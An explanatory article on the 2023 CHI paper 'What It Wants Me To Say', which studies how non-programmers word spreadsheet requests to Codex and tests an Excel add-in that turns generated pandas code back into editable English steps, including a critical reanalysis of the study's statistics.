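# "What It Wants Me To Say": the 2023 paper by Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues on wording requests to code-writing AI

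## The problem: finding words that a code-writing model will act on correctly

*What It Wants Me To Say* (2023), a research paper by Michael Xieyang Liu, Advait Sarkar and five colleagues, studies people who ask a computer in everyday English to write small programs for them. A request can be worded in countless ways, many of which look equally good to the person typing, but only a small share reliably produce the program that person meant. Someone who has never learned to program has little to help them tell which wordings will work. The paper describes this difficulty, proposes an interface that shows people effective wording as they work, and tests it with 24 participants.

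The paper appeared in the proceedings of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, held in Hamburg in April 2023, and received an honorable mention. All seven authors worked at Microsoft Research. Liu was also a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, where he submitted his dissertation, *Tool Support for Knowledge Foraging, Structuring, and Transfer During Online Sensemaking*, in August 2023. He had given a talk at Microsoft Research under nearly the same title as the paper in August 2022, when code-writing language models were still new to most people outside software development.

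### Who the users are, and what Codex is

An end-user programmer is someone who programs to get other work done. In *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011) define the term by the programmer's purpose, not skill. Professionals write code for other people to use, while a teacher who builds a spreadsheet to track test scores only wants the scores. A veteran developer who writes a quick script for private use is also doing end-user programming. Ko and colleagues cite a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work. Not all of the 55 million write formulas, but many do, and their mistakes can be expensive. A Texas oil firm lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in one spreadsheet formula.

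Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned with end-user programmers who have little or no training. These programmers stand to gain the most from programming in English, since they already know it. They are also poorly equipped to guess what a code generator needs from them, because they do not know what operations it can use.

The code generator in the study was Codex, a model from OpenAI. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge collections of text, typically to predict the next word. OpenAI made Codex by further training one such model, GPT-3, on publicly available source code, so that it could continue an English description with a matching program. Codex was useful, but it made enough mistakes that its output needed checking. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with automatic tests, it solved an average of 47 on the first attempt. That is weak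 by present standards, and a current model would probably avoid some of the failures that Codex's users ran into.

### What abstraction matching means

Long before language models, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, called the general problem a "gulf of execution" between a person's goals and the terms in which a machine accepts commands. They also described a "gulf of evaluation" between what the machine displays and the person's judgement of whether it has done the job. Designers narrow the gulf of execution by making commands match the way users think, but they cannot do this once and for all, because the distance depends on the task the user has in mind as well as on the interface.

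Liu and colleagues divide this gulf into parts and address only the last, choosing the words. Their example is a cook using a voice assistant on a phone. The cook starts with an intent, to keep an egg from overcooking, and this step can already fail if the cook wants something the assistant can't do. If the intent is feasible, the cook still has to work out that a two-minute timer would achieve it. The cook then has to choose how to ask for the timer. English offers many ways to do so, but the voice assistants of the time responded correctly to only a small number of them.

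Abstraction matching is the task of choosing an utterance (a request in everyday or near-everyday language) that the system will reliably turn into the action the user intends. The user already has a well-formed intent but must express it with the right vocabulary, grammar and level of detail. For example, an estate agent would naturally ask a spreadsheet "which is the largest house", but the spreadsheet may have a column for constructed area and none for largeness. The abstraction gap is the distance between the agent's wording and the level of detail at which the system acts.

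For the parts of the gulf Liu and colleagues draw on Ko, Myers and Aung (2004), in *Six Learning Barriers in End-User Programming Systems*, a study of beginners learning the language Visual Basic.NET. As Ko, in *Barriers to Successful End-User Programming*, later summarised it, he observed more than thirty students who could turn to teaching assistants when they felt unable to get past a problem. The assistants wrote down what each student was stuck on and what the student had tried. Ko sorted the problems into six barriers, three of which matter here:

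- *Selection*: finding a piece of code that produces the behavior one wants, such as tracking time.
- *Use*: learning how to operate that piece of code, such as how to start and stop the timer.
- *Coordination*: learning the rules by which pieces communicate, such as how to send data from one form to another.

The cook who doesn't think of using a timer has run into the selection barrier. Abstraction matching belongs with the use and coordination barriers, and its particular form comes from the user typing English. A programming language has a strict grammar and a fairly fixed level of detail, so a learner has something definite to master. English can express the same request at almost any level of detail, and an interface that accepts it gives few signs of which level is needed.

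### Why language models make the problem fuzzy

The term comes from *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), four of whose six authors later wrote the 2023 paper with Liu. The 2022 paper gathered usability studies of code-writing models, blog posts by professional programmers, and discussions on the forum Hacker News. It called the problem *fuzzy* abstraction matching to mark what language models had changed.

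Earlier interfaces required users to have a very exact idea of the machine's terms before expressing anything, and a request outside those terms usually failed outright. The failure was annoying, but it showed users that they needed to try a different wording. A language model accepts nearly anything, from a vague wish to step-by-step instructions that are almost code, and generates a program. If the program does the wrong thing, users cannot easily tell whether the wording was too loose, a column name was slightly off, or the task was beyond the model altogether. Liu and colleagues note that users may also struggle to learn from the result, because the model may interpret a request in a way that is opaque to them and hard to generalise from.

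In the material that Sarkar and colleagues collected, one programmer asked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on Codex, to "binarize" an array and got wrong code. The request worked once the programmer specified which value should become 1 and which should become 0. This is a typical repair, but a user who keeps adding detail can end up writing pseudocode. One Hacker News commenter dismissed the comments people write for Copilot as "just another very inefficient programming language". Another liked being free to be painstaking in one place and casual in the next. Sarkar and colleagues attribute both reactions to the same flexibility, which lets people get usable results sooner but makes it harder to get the most out of the tool.

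People do not seem to learn which wording works through practice alone, or at least not quickly. In a study by Jiang and colleagues that Sarkar and colleagues review, 14 participants had a week to complete two website-building tasks with a language model. When the model failed, they narrowed the request or swapped words, but no strategy worked noticeably better than the others. Participants struggled to understand what the model could handle and what "syntax" it required.

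Sarkar and colleagues define the problem more broadly than the 2023 paper does. They include working out what the system can and cannot do, which Liu and colleagues set aside as a separate, earlier problem. The narrower definition is easier to study, but it assumes a clear and feasible intent, which real users do not always have. Sarkar and colleagues also review an experiment by Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig, in which 60% of the requests that 31 participants wrote were too poorly specified for a human expert to turn into code. Knowing which phrasing works best with the system would not have fixed those requests, because they lacked information that only the user could supply. This is underspecification, in which users leave out requirements they have, and to someone reading the request it looks much the same as a badly matched utterance. Someone who asks for "the new houses" may have a cutoff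 year in mind and think it too obvious to type, or may not have settled on one yet.

The other qualification is that all of this evidence dates from 2022 or before. The complaint has continued since Codex, and *SimStep* (2025), which presents a tool for building interactive simulations, lists ambiguous prompts, underspecified behavior and limited control among the problems people have when they program by prompting. But there are signs that the models' part of the problem shrinks as they improve. *From Abstraction to Action* (2026) compares how accurately six models lay out tiles from verbal instructions. All six were more accurate when they first translated the instructions into a small purpose-built programming language, by 13.3 to 25.8% for the three weakest and by 8.6 to 14.5% for the three strongest. The stronger models needed this translation step less.

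### Spreadsheet users without guidance

Most of what Sarkar and colleagues collected came from people who could read the code they got back. For end-user programmers, they relied on a study of GridBook, a spreadsheet that accepts formulas in natural language, which Srinivasa Ragavan, Hou and colleagues built and tested with 20 data analysts. The analysts were no slower than with ordinary spreadsheets. But according to Sarkar and colleagues, they had to refine their requests several times to get the result they wanted, if they got it at all, and they checked results mostly by eye. GridBook used a deep-learning parser to work out formulas from the text, so it was still unclear whether people would have the same troubles with Codex.

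Liu and colleagues checked this in a formative study, an informal trial that designers run before settling on a design. They recruited five people through UserTesting.com, all of whom wrote spreadsheet formulas for work. One had some experience with C++, and the others had never programmed in the usual sense. Each spent about half an hour with a prototype that had only a box for typing requests and a spreadsheet where the results appeared. It gave no advice on wording and did not show the code.

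Participants liked the system when it worked, since it spared them searching the web for the right formula. When it failed, they could only guess how to fix their requests. One request, "add space flight and space walks", produced two new columns, each multiplying a count of flights or walks by a number of hours. "Add" can mean *sum* or *insert*, and the code seems to fit the second reading, but nobody could have known that without seeing the code. One participant wondered, "should I be careful about pluralization or cases". On average, participants reworded a request twice before abandoning the system, saying they would rather write a formula themselves or consult Google.

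Participants learned little more from success than from failure. When a request worked, they could not tell whether the reason was the choice of words, the level of detail, or the mention of an exact column name, so they could not repeat the approach on a different problem. This may be the study's most telling observation, because it shows that a better success rate would not by itself give users a mental model, a working idea of what the system can do and how to ask for it.

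Participants also had trouble trusting the system. One complained that "non-determinism is a pain" and contrasted the system with formulas, whose results he could anticipate. Liu and colleagues describe running Codex at its least random setting, so part of what he noticed may have been sensitivity to small changes in wording, which feels random to someone who cannot see the cause. Participants could check a few cells by eye, but they pointed out that this would be hopeless in a table with thousands of rows.

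Five people in half-hour sessions cannot show how common these troubles are, and the researchers do not claim that the sample represents users at large. The researchers were also looking for problems that they and their colleagues had already described. The figure of two rewordings deserves especially little weight, because these participants knew how to write formulas and could easily do so instead. Someone who couldn't might keep rewording for longer. The study does establish that the difficulty arises with Codex in a spreadsheet, among the kind of people the researchers wanted to help.

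### Older remedies

Designers of natural-language interfaces had been working on the problem for decades, and Liu and colleagues review what they tried. The most common remedy is to show users an example command. Microsoft's assistant Cortana suggested "What's on my calendar tomorrow?", which works, but users learn almost nothing from it about what else they can ask. They might reasonably infer that Cortana could also answer "What's on my boss's calendar tomorrow?" or "What's on the television tomorrow?", but it could answer neither. The example is also useless to anyone who does not keep a calendar. Users of such a system end up learning a list of separate commands without any general rules for forming new ones.

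Tutorials can go further, for instance by teaching people to break a large request into small steps. But they take time, and end-user programmers are by definition trying to get something else done. Ko found that they tend to see programming barriers as distractions from their real work, and they would probably see a lesson in phrasing requests the same way.

Another approach is to make the system's behavior predictable by accepting only a limited vocabulary and grammar within one narrow field of application. AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, is close to an ordinary programming language with English keywords, so a user writes *set word to "Apple"* where other languages use an equals sign. Such systems are less flexible, and the user again has to learn a special notation, one that looks deceptively like English.

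Menus remove the guesswork by letting people assemble a request from visible parts. Blocks-based programming languages similarly show the available actions in a toolbox, which also helps with the selection barrier. Liu and colleagues name no specific drawback for menus, but a menu can offer only what its designers put there, while a model like Codex is appealing because it can write programs nobody listed in advance.

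Machine-learning researchers had tried to get better code through prompt engineering, which to them means adding material such as examples, a description of the table, or the name of the programming language to the user's text before it reaches the model. This can improve the code a good deal, but users don't see it happen, so they learn nothing from it about how to word their next request. Other systems ask the user clarifying questions or offer a choice between interpretations, but many of these assume the user understands code.

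Liu and colleagues wanted an example that came from the user's own request and matched something the system could do. To get one, they took the code Codex had just written and translated it back into plain English steps, which the user can edit and send again.

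## How the system turns hidden code back into editable instructions

Liu and colleagues call this technique grounded abstraction matching and the English version of the program a grounded utterance. If the user sends the utterance back unedited, it should produce the same result. Its steps are grounded in what the system can do, because they describe code that has just run, and in the user's task, because that code came from the user's request. The comparison system in the experiment gave general advice to split a task into steps, which was not grounded in either.

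An explanation of code for a beginner can use an analogy or skip a detail, as long as the reader comes to understand the program. A grounded utterance also has to work as a command, so its wording must suit Codex as well as the reader. Some other interfaces show users how they parsed a request, for instance by marking which column they matched to each word. This can reveal a misreading, but users still have to think of a better wording themselves. Codex produces no readable parse on its way from text to code, so the translation has to start from the finished program.

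### From request to result and back

The prototype is an add-in for Microsoft Excel, with a panel beside the spreadsheet. When the user types a request and clicks "Go", the software builds a prompt, the text that Codex will continue. The prompt names the programming language Python and pandas, a Python library of operations for working with tables. It also contains the user's table, converted into a dataframe (the pandas format for tables), and ends with the request, written as a code comment. Liu and colleagues chose Python because Codex was good at it, and pandas because many common data tasks need only a short chain of its operations.

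Codex, running at its least random setting (a "temperature" of 0), then continues the prompt with a program. Liu and colleagues made it stop when it began a new comment line, because Codex tended to put comments between self-contained solutions.

The user never sees the Python program. It runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that improves security and saves users from installing Python. If the result is a new column or row, the software adds it to the user's table. A single number or a whole new table appears only in the side panel.

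The panel then lists the steps of the grounded utterance in text boxes, where the user can edit, delete or add to them. Clicking "Update & Go" joins the steps into one request, and the process starts again. Codex writes a new program from the steps rather than patching the earlier one, so even a part that the user left alone may come out differently.

### Finding an error in a table of astronauts

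Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented journalist, Sherry, who has a spreadsheet about astronauts. One column gives each astronaut's total hours in space, and another lists their missions, separated by commas. Sherry types "calculate average mission length". The table has no column for the number of missions, so the program Codex writes counts how often "STS", the prefix of Space Shuttle missions, appears in the list and divides the hours by that count. A new column appears with some cells empty, and the panel shows two steps. The first creates a column for mission length, and the second fills it with "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count STS from column Missions".

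The experiment used a similar table of 23 astronauts. When worked through by hand, this rule gives the right average for 17 of them. Three cells stay blank because Buzz Aldrin, William Anders and Neil Armstrong flew only Gemini and Apollo missions, so the program divides their hours by zero. The other three astronauts get a plausible but wrong number. Joseph Acaba, for example, flew once on the Shuttle and once on a Russian Soyuz, but the program counts only one mission and reports an average of 3307 hours, twice the true figure. Joseph Allen's average is wrong because the table misspells "STS-5" as "ST-5".

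| Astronaut | Missions listed | Total hours | Hours ÷ count of "STS" | Hours ÷ (commas + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Altman | STS-90, STS-106, STS-109, STS-125 | 1236 | 309 | 309 |
| Buzz Aldrin | Gemini 12, Apollo 11 | 289 | blank | 144.5 |
| Joseph Acaba | STS-119, ISS-31/32 | 3307 | 3307 | 1653.5 |
| Joseph Allen | ST-5, STS 51-A | 313 | 313 | 156.5 |
| Michael Barratt | ISS-19/20, STS-133 | 5075 | 5075 | 2537.5 |

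Sherry notices the blanks, reads the second step and sees that the program looks for "STS", which some rows do not contain. She realises that the number of missions is the number of commas plus one, rewrites the step accordingly and clicks "Update & Go". This fills in the blanks and also corrects the averages for Acaba, Allen and Barratt, which she may never have suspected were wrong.

Without the steps, she could still have spotted the blanks, but she would not have known what caused them. She might have filled in three cells by hand and published the wrong figure for Acaba. If her table had included only Shuttle-era astronauts, there might have been no blanks, and the only clue would have been the wording of the second step. To recognize that clue, she would have needed to know that not every mission name starts with "STS". Making such choices without telling the user is still a problem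 in systems that turn questions into database queries. In one example from *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026), an actor's share is 0.0016 or 0.0087 depending on whether the query divides by casting credits or by films.

### How the translation works

Liu and colleagues described the code with a translator that follows fixed rules, rather than with a language model. A given program therefore always produces the same steps, and an operation tends to keep the same name from one request to the next. Users repeatedly see a small set of phrases, such as "create column" and "select rows where", which they can learn and reuse. A language model could probably have described more kinds of program in smoother English, but it might describe something the code does not do. Liu and colleagues suggest trying one in future work.

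The translator first turns the Python into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure that records which parts of an expression belong together. For Sherry's program, the tree has a division at the top, with the column of hours on one branch and the count of "STS" on the other.

The next stage converts this into what Liu and colleagues call a task-centric representation, which keeps every operation that matters to the calculation and drops details that exist only because of how Python or pandas is written. One such detail is the `.str` in `df['Missions'].str.count('STS')`, the pandas code for counting "STS". It makes pandas treat the contents of the column as text, and would mean nothing to someone who does not know Python.

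The translator needs the type of each thing in the program, such as table, column or piece of text. Python uses square brackets for several purposes. `df['Missions']` selects a column from a table, while `df['Missions'].str[0]` takes the first character of each cell in it. A translator that went by punctuation alone would describe both the same way. Types also let it use more helpful words, such as "first letter" or "first word" instead of "first element". The pandas expression `.shape` gives a table's dimensions as a pair of numbers, and the translator has a label for each, so it can render `.shape[0]` as "number of rows".

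The translator builds a tree of English phrases from this representation, then lays it out as steps. An operation that acts on one thing becomes its own step, so a program that only counts "STS" would become "select column Missions" followed by "calculate count STS". A division acts on two things and would be awkward to split up this way, so the translator describes it on one line. This is why Sherry's second step contains the whole calculation.

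The rules cover common work with tables: selecting rows and columns, arithmetic, grouping, totals and averages, splitting or replacing text, and handling dates. They do not cover programs that define their own functions, use list comprehensions (a compact Python notation for building a list) or contain control flow, such as loops and if-statements. The panel shows no steps for such programs. This happened for 13 of the 159 requests participants made with the grounded system, or about once per person.

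Those gaps could hide mistakes. When one participant asked for average flight hours per mission, Codex skipped the calculation and wrote a ready-made list of numbers into the new column, which it could do because the prompt contained the table. The first three numbers were correct, but the fourth gave Thomas Akers an average of 407 hours instead of 203.5 (814 hours over four missions). The system produced no steps that could have shown the participant that the numbers hadn't been calculated.

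### Do the steps lead back to the same result?

If Codex writes a new program each time, the steps are useful as commands only if they usually produce the result they describe. Liu and colleagues tested this by simulating a user who leaves the steps unedited. They sent a request to Codex, translated the resulting program into steps, sent those steps back and compared the two outcomes. They did this with 126 requests based on spreadsheet questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow and 191 requests that participants typed during the experiment. Both figures include only requests for which the translator could produce steps.

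The second program gave the same output as the first in 85.7% of the Stack Overflow cases and 84.8% of the participants' cases, ignoring differences in column names. The code was identical less often, in 58.7% and 72.8% of cases respectively. Differences in the code matter less to users, since Codex often added harmless lines, such as a command to print the table.

Round-trip stability of about 85% means that roughly one in seven recommended wordings changes the result. Liu and colleagues considered this good enough for studying the idea but acknowledged room for improvement. A user who edits one step and gets a different answer can't be sure that the edit caused it. The interface is also meant to teach people which wording works, but about one in seven of its examples does not work.

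The test does not measure whether an answer is correct. Sherry's original steps would pass if they led back to 3307 hours for Acaba, and they should, because the steps are supposed to reflect the program that ran, including its mistakes. The test may also be somewhat too easy to pass, since two different programs can give the same results on a small table. Counting "STS" and counting commas give the same averages for 17 of the 23 astronauts, and on a table of Shuttle pilots they might match on every row. The participants' 191 requests all came from a handful of tasks, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The test also does not measure how well Codex handled steps that a user had edited, and editing is what the boxes are for.

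### Wording that has to suit both people and Codex

The steps have to be readable to someone who has never programmed and precise enough for Codex, and these aims sometimes conflict. Programmers call a piece of text a "string". The word works very well with Codex but means nothing to most spreadsheet users. Liu and colleagues replaced it with "text" after checking that Codex interpreted "text" consistently. They faced a similar choice between "average", which is friendlier, and "mean", which is the name of the Python function.

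Counting positions was harder because Python numbers the items in a list from 0. If a user asked for "the first item", Codex correctly wrote code that fetched item 0. If the user asked for "the item in position 1", it fetched item 1, which is the second in the list. This looks inconsistent to someone who doesn't know Python's convention. Liu and colleagues had the software add 1 to such numbers before showing them to the user, and subtract 1 before sending the request to Codex. This hides the problem, but the wording on the screen then differs slightly from what Codex receives. A user who got used to counting from 1 might get the wrong item in another tool.

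In other places the system left code untranslated. One participant's program split the list of missions at the commas and counted the pieces, but the panel showed the last step only as "len", Python's abbreviation for length. Another participant saw a step about replacing `\b\w+\b` with nothing. That pattern is a regular expression, a code for describing patterns in text, and it matches any whole word. Codex would have had little trouble with either step, but a reader without programming experience could not check them or learn much from them.

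### When one sentence fits two calculations

Those steps are at least visibly obscure. A more serious problem is a step that reads smoothly and can mean two different things, as happened to a participant whom the paper labels P26. P26 was working on the astronaut table and asked for the hours divided by the number of items in the missions column. Codex wrote this calculation:

`df['Space Flight (hr)'] / df['Missions'].str.count(',') + 1`

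Python divides before it adds, so the program divides the hours by the number of commas and then adds 1. For Acaba, whose list contains one comma, this gives 3308. The correct program would add 1 to the number of commas before dividing, giving 1653.5.

The panel displayed the program as "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count "," from column Missions + 1". This can also be read as the correct method, so someone checking the step could easily approve it. P26 put parentheses around the count and the 1 and sent the steps back. The panel then displayed the original sentence again, without the parentheses.

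If Codex followed the parentheses, two programs that give different results for every astronaut in the table had identical descriptions. The translator's other output suggests that its rules would cause this. When another participant's program counted the commas and added 1, without any division, the translator wrote "count "," from column Missions + 1". Adding "divided by" before that phrase produces the sentence P26 saw. The syntax tree records which operation comes first, but the translator loses this information when it flattens the tree into a line of English. Such ambiguities may also explain some of the failures in the round-trip test, since Codex, like a human reader, has to infer the grouping.

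The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned about this general problem in *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"* (1979), which Liu and colleagues cite. He argued that formal notation is valuable because its few simple rules exclude a great deal of nonsense that is very hard to avoid in ordinary language. He thought that what people call the naturalness of their native language is largely the ease with which they can use it to say things whose absurdity is not obvious. He therefore regarded formal symbols as a convenience and doubted that programming would be easier without them.

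P26's case supports him on this point. The English sentence hid a mistake that anyone who knows the order of operations would see in the Python, and P26 tried to fix it by adding formal notation to the English. But most of the people Liu and colleagues had in mind cannot read the Python, so without the imperfect English they would have no description at all. English can also be quite adequate for revealing some errors. In Sherry's example, anyone who knows a little about space flight can see that counting "STS" is the wrong way to count missions. The steps seem better at revealing that a program uses the wrong parts than that it combines the right ones in the wrong order.

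The translator could remove this ambiguity fairly easily by keeping the parentheses, or by giving the number of missions its own column and dividing by that column in a separate step. Another participant, P6, asked for the calculation in roughly this form, and the resulting steps made the grouping clear. But the second step was to "create column Space Flight (hr)" from the hours divided by the mission count, and the table already had a column with that name. In pandas, creating it again replaces the original data. The prototype did not allow programs to overwrite a user's columns, but P6 could not have told from the word "create" that this program would attempt it.

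## The experiment with 24 participants and what it shows

Liu and colleagues tested whether imperfect steps still help people more than general advice on how to write a request. They gave 12 people the system with grounded utterances (the grounded condition) and 12 others a version that offered advice instead (the ungrounded condition). Nobody used both, because what a person learned from one version would have affected how they used the other.

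The researchers recruited participants from 11 industries through emails and social media, and balanced the two groups by gender and experience before assigning people at random. Each session took about 65 minutes over a video call, with the participant remotely controlling a computer that had Excel and the prototype installed. After a short tutorial and a practice task, participants had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks:

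- *Super Bowl*: find out how many times New Orleans has won the American football championship, using a table of 24 games.
- *Astronauts*: add a column with each astronaut's average mission length, as Sherry did.
- *Houses*: add a column showing whether a house dates from 1970 or later, has a basement and has had a renovation.

Participants said what they were thinking as they worked. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires about workload and usability and gave an interview.

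The researchers made the task descriptions long-winded and indirect to avoid giving participants the wording for their requests. To check whether this worked, they compared participants' first requests, counting how many single-character changes would turn one into another. The median number of changes was 66% of a typical request's length for the Super Bowl task, 72% for the astronauts and 86% for the houses, which they took as a sign that people had used their own words. This is less convincing for the Super Bowl task, because its description asked for "the number of superbowls the city of New Orleans has won" and the participant labelled P5 typed exactly that.

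### The version that gave advice

The ungrounded version used the same code generator as the grounded version and displayed results the same way. Instead of listing its steps, it showed three pieces of advice, which the researchers took from earlier work on getting good results from language models.

The first was to split the task up. Participants had the same editable boxes as in the grounded version, under the heading "Describe the task in steps", but had to fill them in themselves. The second was to say what kind of result they expected, such as a single value or new columns, and whether it should contain numbers, words or true/false values. The software added this choice to the request, so one participant's request ended with "Return type: new columns of number". The last was to avoid relying on background knowledge. Participants had a switch labelled "Final check" for confirming that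 Codex could interpret the request from the spreadsheet alone. The switch was there only to make them reconsider their wording and did not change what Codex received.

Liu and colleagues considered a bare request box a straw man for comparison, because the formative study and earlier research had already found that people struggle with one. They compared the grounded version with a stronger alternative instead, which makes any advantage it has more meaningful. But every participant had help, so the results cannot show how much either version improves on having no help.

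The comparison also cannot show which feature of the grounded version caused any difference. An ordinary explanation of the code might help people spot mistakes even if they gained nothing from its wording. A third group that could read the steps but not edit them would have helped to separate the effect of reading an explanation from the effect of being able to edit its wording and send it back.

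### Games hosted and games won

The Super Bowl task shows how the steps can reveal that Codex has misread a question. P27, in the grounded condition, asked "how many superbowls has the city of New Orleans won". Codex wrote a program that counted the rows with New Orleans in the "Host City" column, so its answer, 3, was the number of games in the table that the city had hosted. The city's team, the New Orleans Saints, had won only one.

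The number 3 doesn't look wrong, but anyone who understands the question can recognise the mistake in the first step in the panel, which was "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans". P27 then asked about the New Orleans Saints by name, and Codex searched the "Winner" column. P5 had the same problem and fixed it by editing the steps. P24 had mentioned "the winners column" in a request, but Codex still used the host city. P24 recognised the problem as soon as they read the steps.

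The word "city" in the task description may have made this error more likely, since it matches part of the column's name. But Codex also counted the games held in New Orleans when P9 left the word out and asked how many Super Bowls "New Orleans" had won.

P12, in the ungrounded condition, named the right column from the start and asked for a count of the rows containing "New Orleans". Codex counted only cells that matched those words exactly and found none, because the cell reads "New Orleans Saints". P12 then proposed a sensible workaround, which was to make a column of cities by dropping the last word of each winner's name and then count the rows containing "New Orleans". Codex instead kept only the last word, turning "New Orleans Saints" into "Saints". P12 could see from the output that something was wrong, but the panel had no description of the code to show what the mistake was.

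The researchers sorted such failures into 12 types. Codex sometimes used the wrong column, chose a plausible but mistaken method, tried to overwrite the user's data, or completed only part of a task. For 55 of the 293 requests, it produced no code or code the prototype could not run. The mix of failures did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Both groups therefore seem to have faced broadly similar problems, so differences in how they responded are easier to attribute to the interface.

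### Success, time and effort

All 24 participants completed all three tasks, and the grounded version did not make them faster.

| Average per participant | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Time for all three tasks | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
| Requests up to the first solution: Super Bowl | 3.17 | 2.33 |
| Requests up to the first solution: astronauts | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| Requests up to the first solution: houses | 4.50 | 2.42 |

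The difference in time was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If the two versions were equally fast, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about 13% of such experiments. Liu and colleagues draw no conclusion about speed, because thinking aloud slows some people down more than others. The two groups also did not differ significantly in their number of requests or their questionnaire answers. In both groups, the median response to each of the five usability statements was "strongly agree".

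These results do not establish that the versions are equally good. With 12 people per group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, or nearly nine minutes here. Because everyone succeeded, the success rate cannot be used to tell whether one version is better.

The definition of success was also lenient. Participants decided when they had finished, and the researchers accepted slight misreadings, such as leaving out a house built *in* 1970. Only three houses in the table meet all the criteria, and one of them was built in 1970, so a participant who misread the question this way would miss a third of the correct answers. The researchers reasoned that such a participant had a clear intent and had only misread the question. That is reasonable in a study of wording, but the reported success of every participant does not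 mean that every answer was right.

On the houses task, the grounded group needed almost twice as many requests as the ungrounded group. A t-test recomputed from the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.06, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Liu and colleagues argue that the extra requests are not necessarily a disadvantage. Codex often handled only one or two of the three criteria, or put them in separate columns. People who could read the steps recognised this as a partial answer and built on it, which takes more requests but wastes less work. This can explain only part of the difference, because the grounded group sent 25 more requests in total before reaching a solution (54 against 29) but moved on to a next step only nine more times.

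### How people reworded their requests

The main case for the grounded version rests on what people did when a request failed. Two researchers compared each request with the one before it and labelled the changes with 16 rewriting strategies. One change could have several labels. These are some of the totals:

| Strategy | What the participant did | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | Moved on to the next part of the task | 19 | 7 |
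| Reduce scope | Asked for less than before | 5 | 1 |
| Self-breakdown | Wrote out steps of their own | 1 | 13 |
| Start over | Kept the goal but wrote an entirely new request | 8 | 12 |
| Code-like syntax | Added symbols or keywords from programming | 23 | 39 |
| Elaborate how | Explained the calculation in more detail | 47 | 48 |
| Specify input columns | Said which columns to use | 52 | 52 |

The most frequent repairs, naming columns and explaining the calculation, were equally common in both groups. Participants apparently did not need grounded utterances to learn that more detail helps.

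The most persuasive difference between the groups is in how often they used the next-step strategy. P24, for example, first had Codex count each astronaut's missions and then asked it to divide the hours in space by that count. On the houses task, where partial answers were common, the grounded group used this strategy 11 times and the ungrounded group twice. People in the ungrounded group were more likely to disregard a partial answer and write out their own steps or add code-like symbols.

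Reducing the scope was rare in both groups. P9 first asked for all three house criteria at once, then cut the request down to the year of construction. Liu and colleagues suggest that the steps gave people a sense of how much they could ask for in one request. This is plausible, but the comparison is based on six rewrites.

The pattern for starting over is harder to interpret. The grounded group started over more often on the Super Bowl task (5 times against 2), but less often on the astronauts (2 against 7) and houses (1 against 3). The researchers' explanation is that starting over on a short task takes little effort, so people who can see that their approach is wrong abandon it quickly, while in a longer task the steps help them see which part is worth keeping. This fits the numbers, but it could explain a difference in either direction, and one or two people who tend to start over could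 have produced much of the pattern.

### A weaker statistical result than the published one

Liu and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether the groups used different strategies overall. They compared 14 strategies, leaving out reusing the system's steps and imitating their style because neither was possible in the ungrounded condition. The test measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected if the groups did not differ. They reported χ² = 70.3 with 13 degrees of freedom, which is very strong evidence of a difference.

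A recomputation from the published totals suggests that this figure is too high. It comes out at exactly 70.3 if one takes the ungrounded counts as the expected values and adds up the following over all 14 strategies:

(grounded count − ungrounded count)² ÷ ungrounded count

This treats the ungrounded counts as a fixed standard, but they come from 12 people and would vary if someone repeated the experiment, just as the grounded counts would. The formula also greatly magnifies differences where the ungrounded count is very small. Reducing the scope, with a grounded count of 5 and an ungrounded count of 1, contributes (5 − 1)² ÷ 1 = 16, or nearly a quarter of the total.

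The usual test for comparing two samples calculates the expected values from both groups combined. On the same counts, it gives a χ² of about 29.4 and a p-value of about 0.006. The groups still differ significantly, but the evidence is much weaker.

Much of the remaining difference comes from self-breakdown, which the interfaces encouraged to different degrees. The ungrounded version told people to describe the task in steps and gave them empty boxes, while the grounded version usually filled the boxes for them. There is a good case for excluding this strategy too, for much the same reason that the researchers excluded the other two. Without it, χ² falls to about 20.2 with 12 degrees of freedom, and the p-value rises to about 0.06.

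Even these figures are probably too favourable. The test requires independent counts, but the 702 labels come from only 24 people, each with their own habits. One person who likes to work in small stages might account for several of the 19 next steps. A better analysis would compare participants instead of individual rewrites, but the published totals do not allow this.

The labels also involved a good deal of judgement. The two researchers initially agreed on 98% of the failure types but only 57.3% of the rewriting strategies, then discussed every disagreement until they settled it. Liu and colleagues say this makes the labels reliable enough for conclusions about their own data, though other researchers might not be able to reproduce them. Another concern is that the researchers could usually tell which condition a request came from while labelling it, because the records included the grounded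 utterances.

The steps may still have affected how people worked. The next-step difference has a clear explanation, and in individual cases people used the steps to find specific mistakes. But the numbers support a modest claim about these 24 people better than a general claim about grounded utterances.

### What participants said they had learned

In the interviews, the grounded group was mostly positive. Eight of the 12 said being specific helped to get good results. Seven said they had picked up words and styles of phrasing from the steps, and four wanted to keep successful steps as documentation for themselves or colleagues. P13, who had little programming experience, described seeing which vocabulary the system was using and being able to "shift my understanding of what it wants me to say", the remark that gave the paper its title.

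Some of what people typed shows signs of this. One of P16's requests on the houses task included "NotEq", a term that the panel used for "not equal to" and that few people would choose in ordinary English. (P16 also misspelled it once, as "NptEq", so P16 probably didn't copy and paste it.) But the researchers found only seven rewrites in which someone imitated the system's style by hand, compared with 25 in which people reused its steps. Only writing a similar sentence unaided, which is harder than editing one on the screen, shows that a person has learned the wording.

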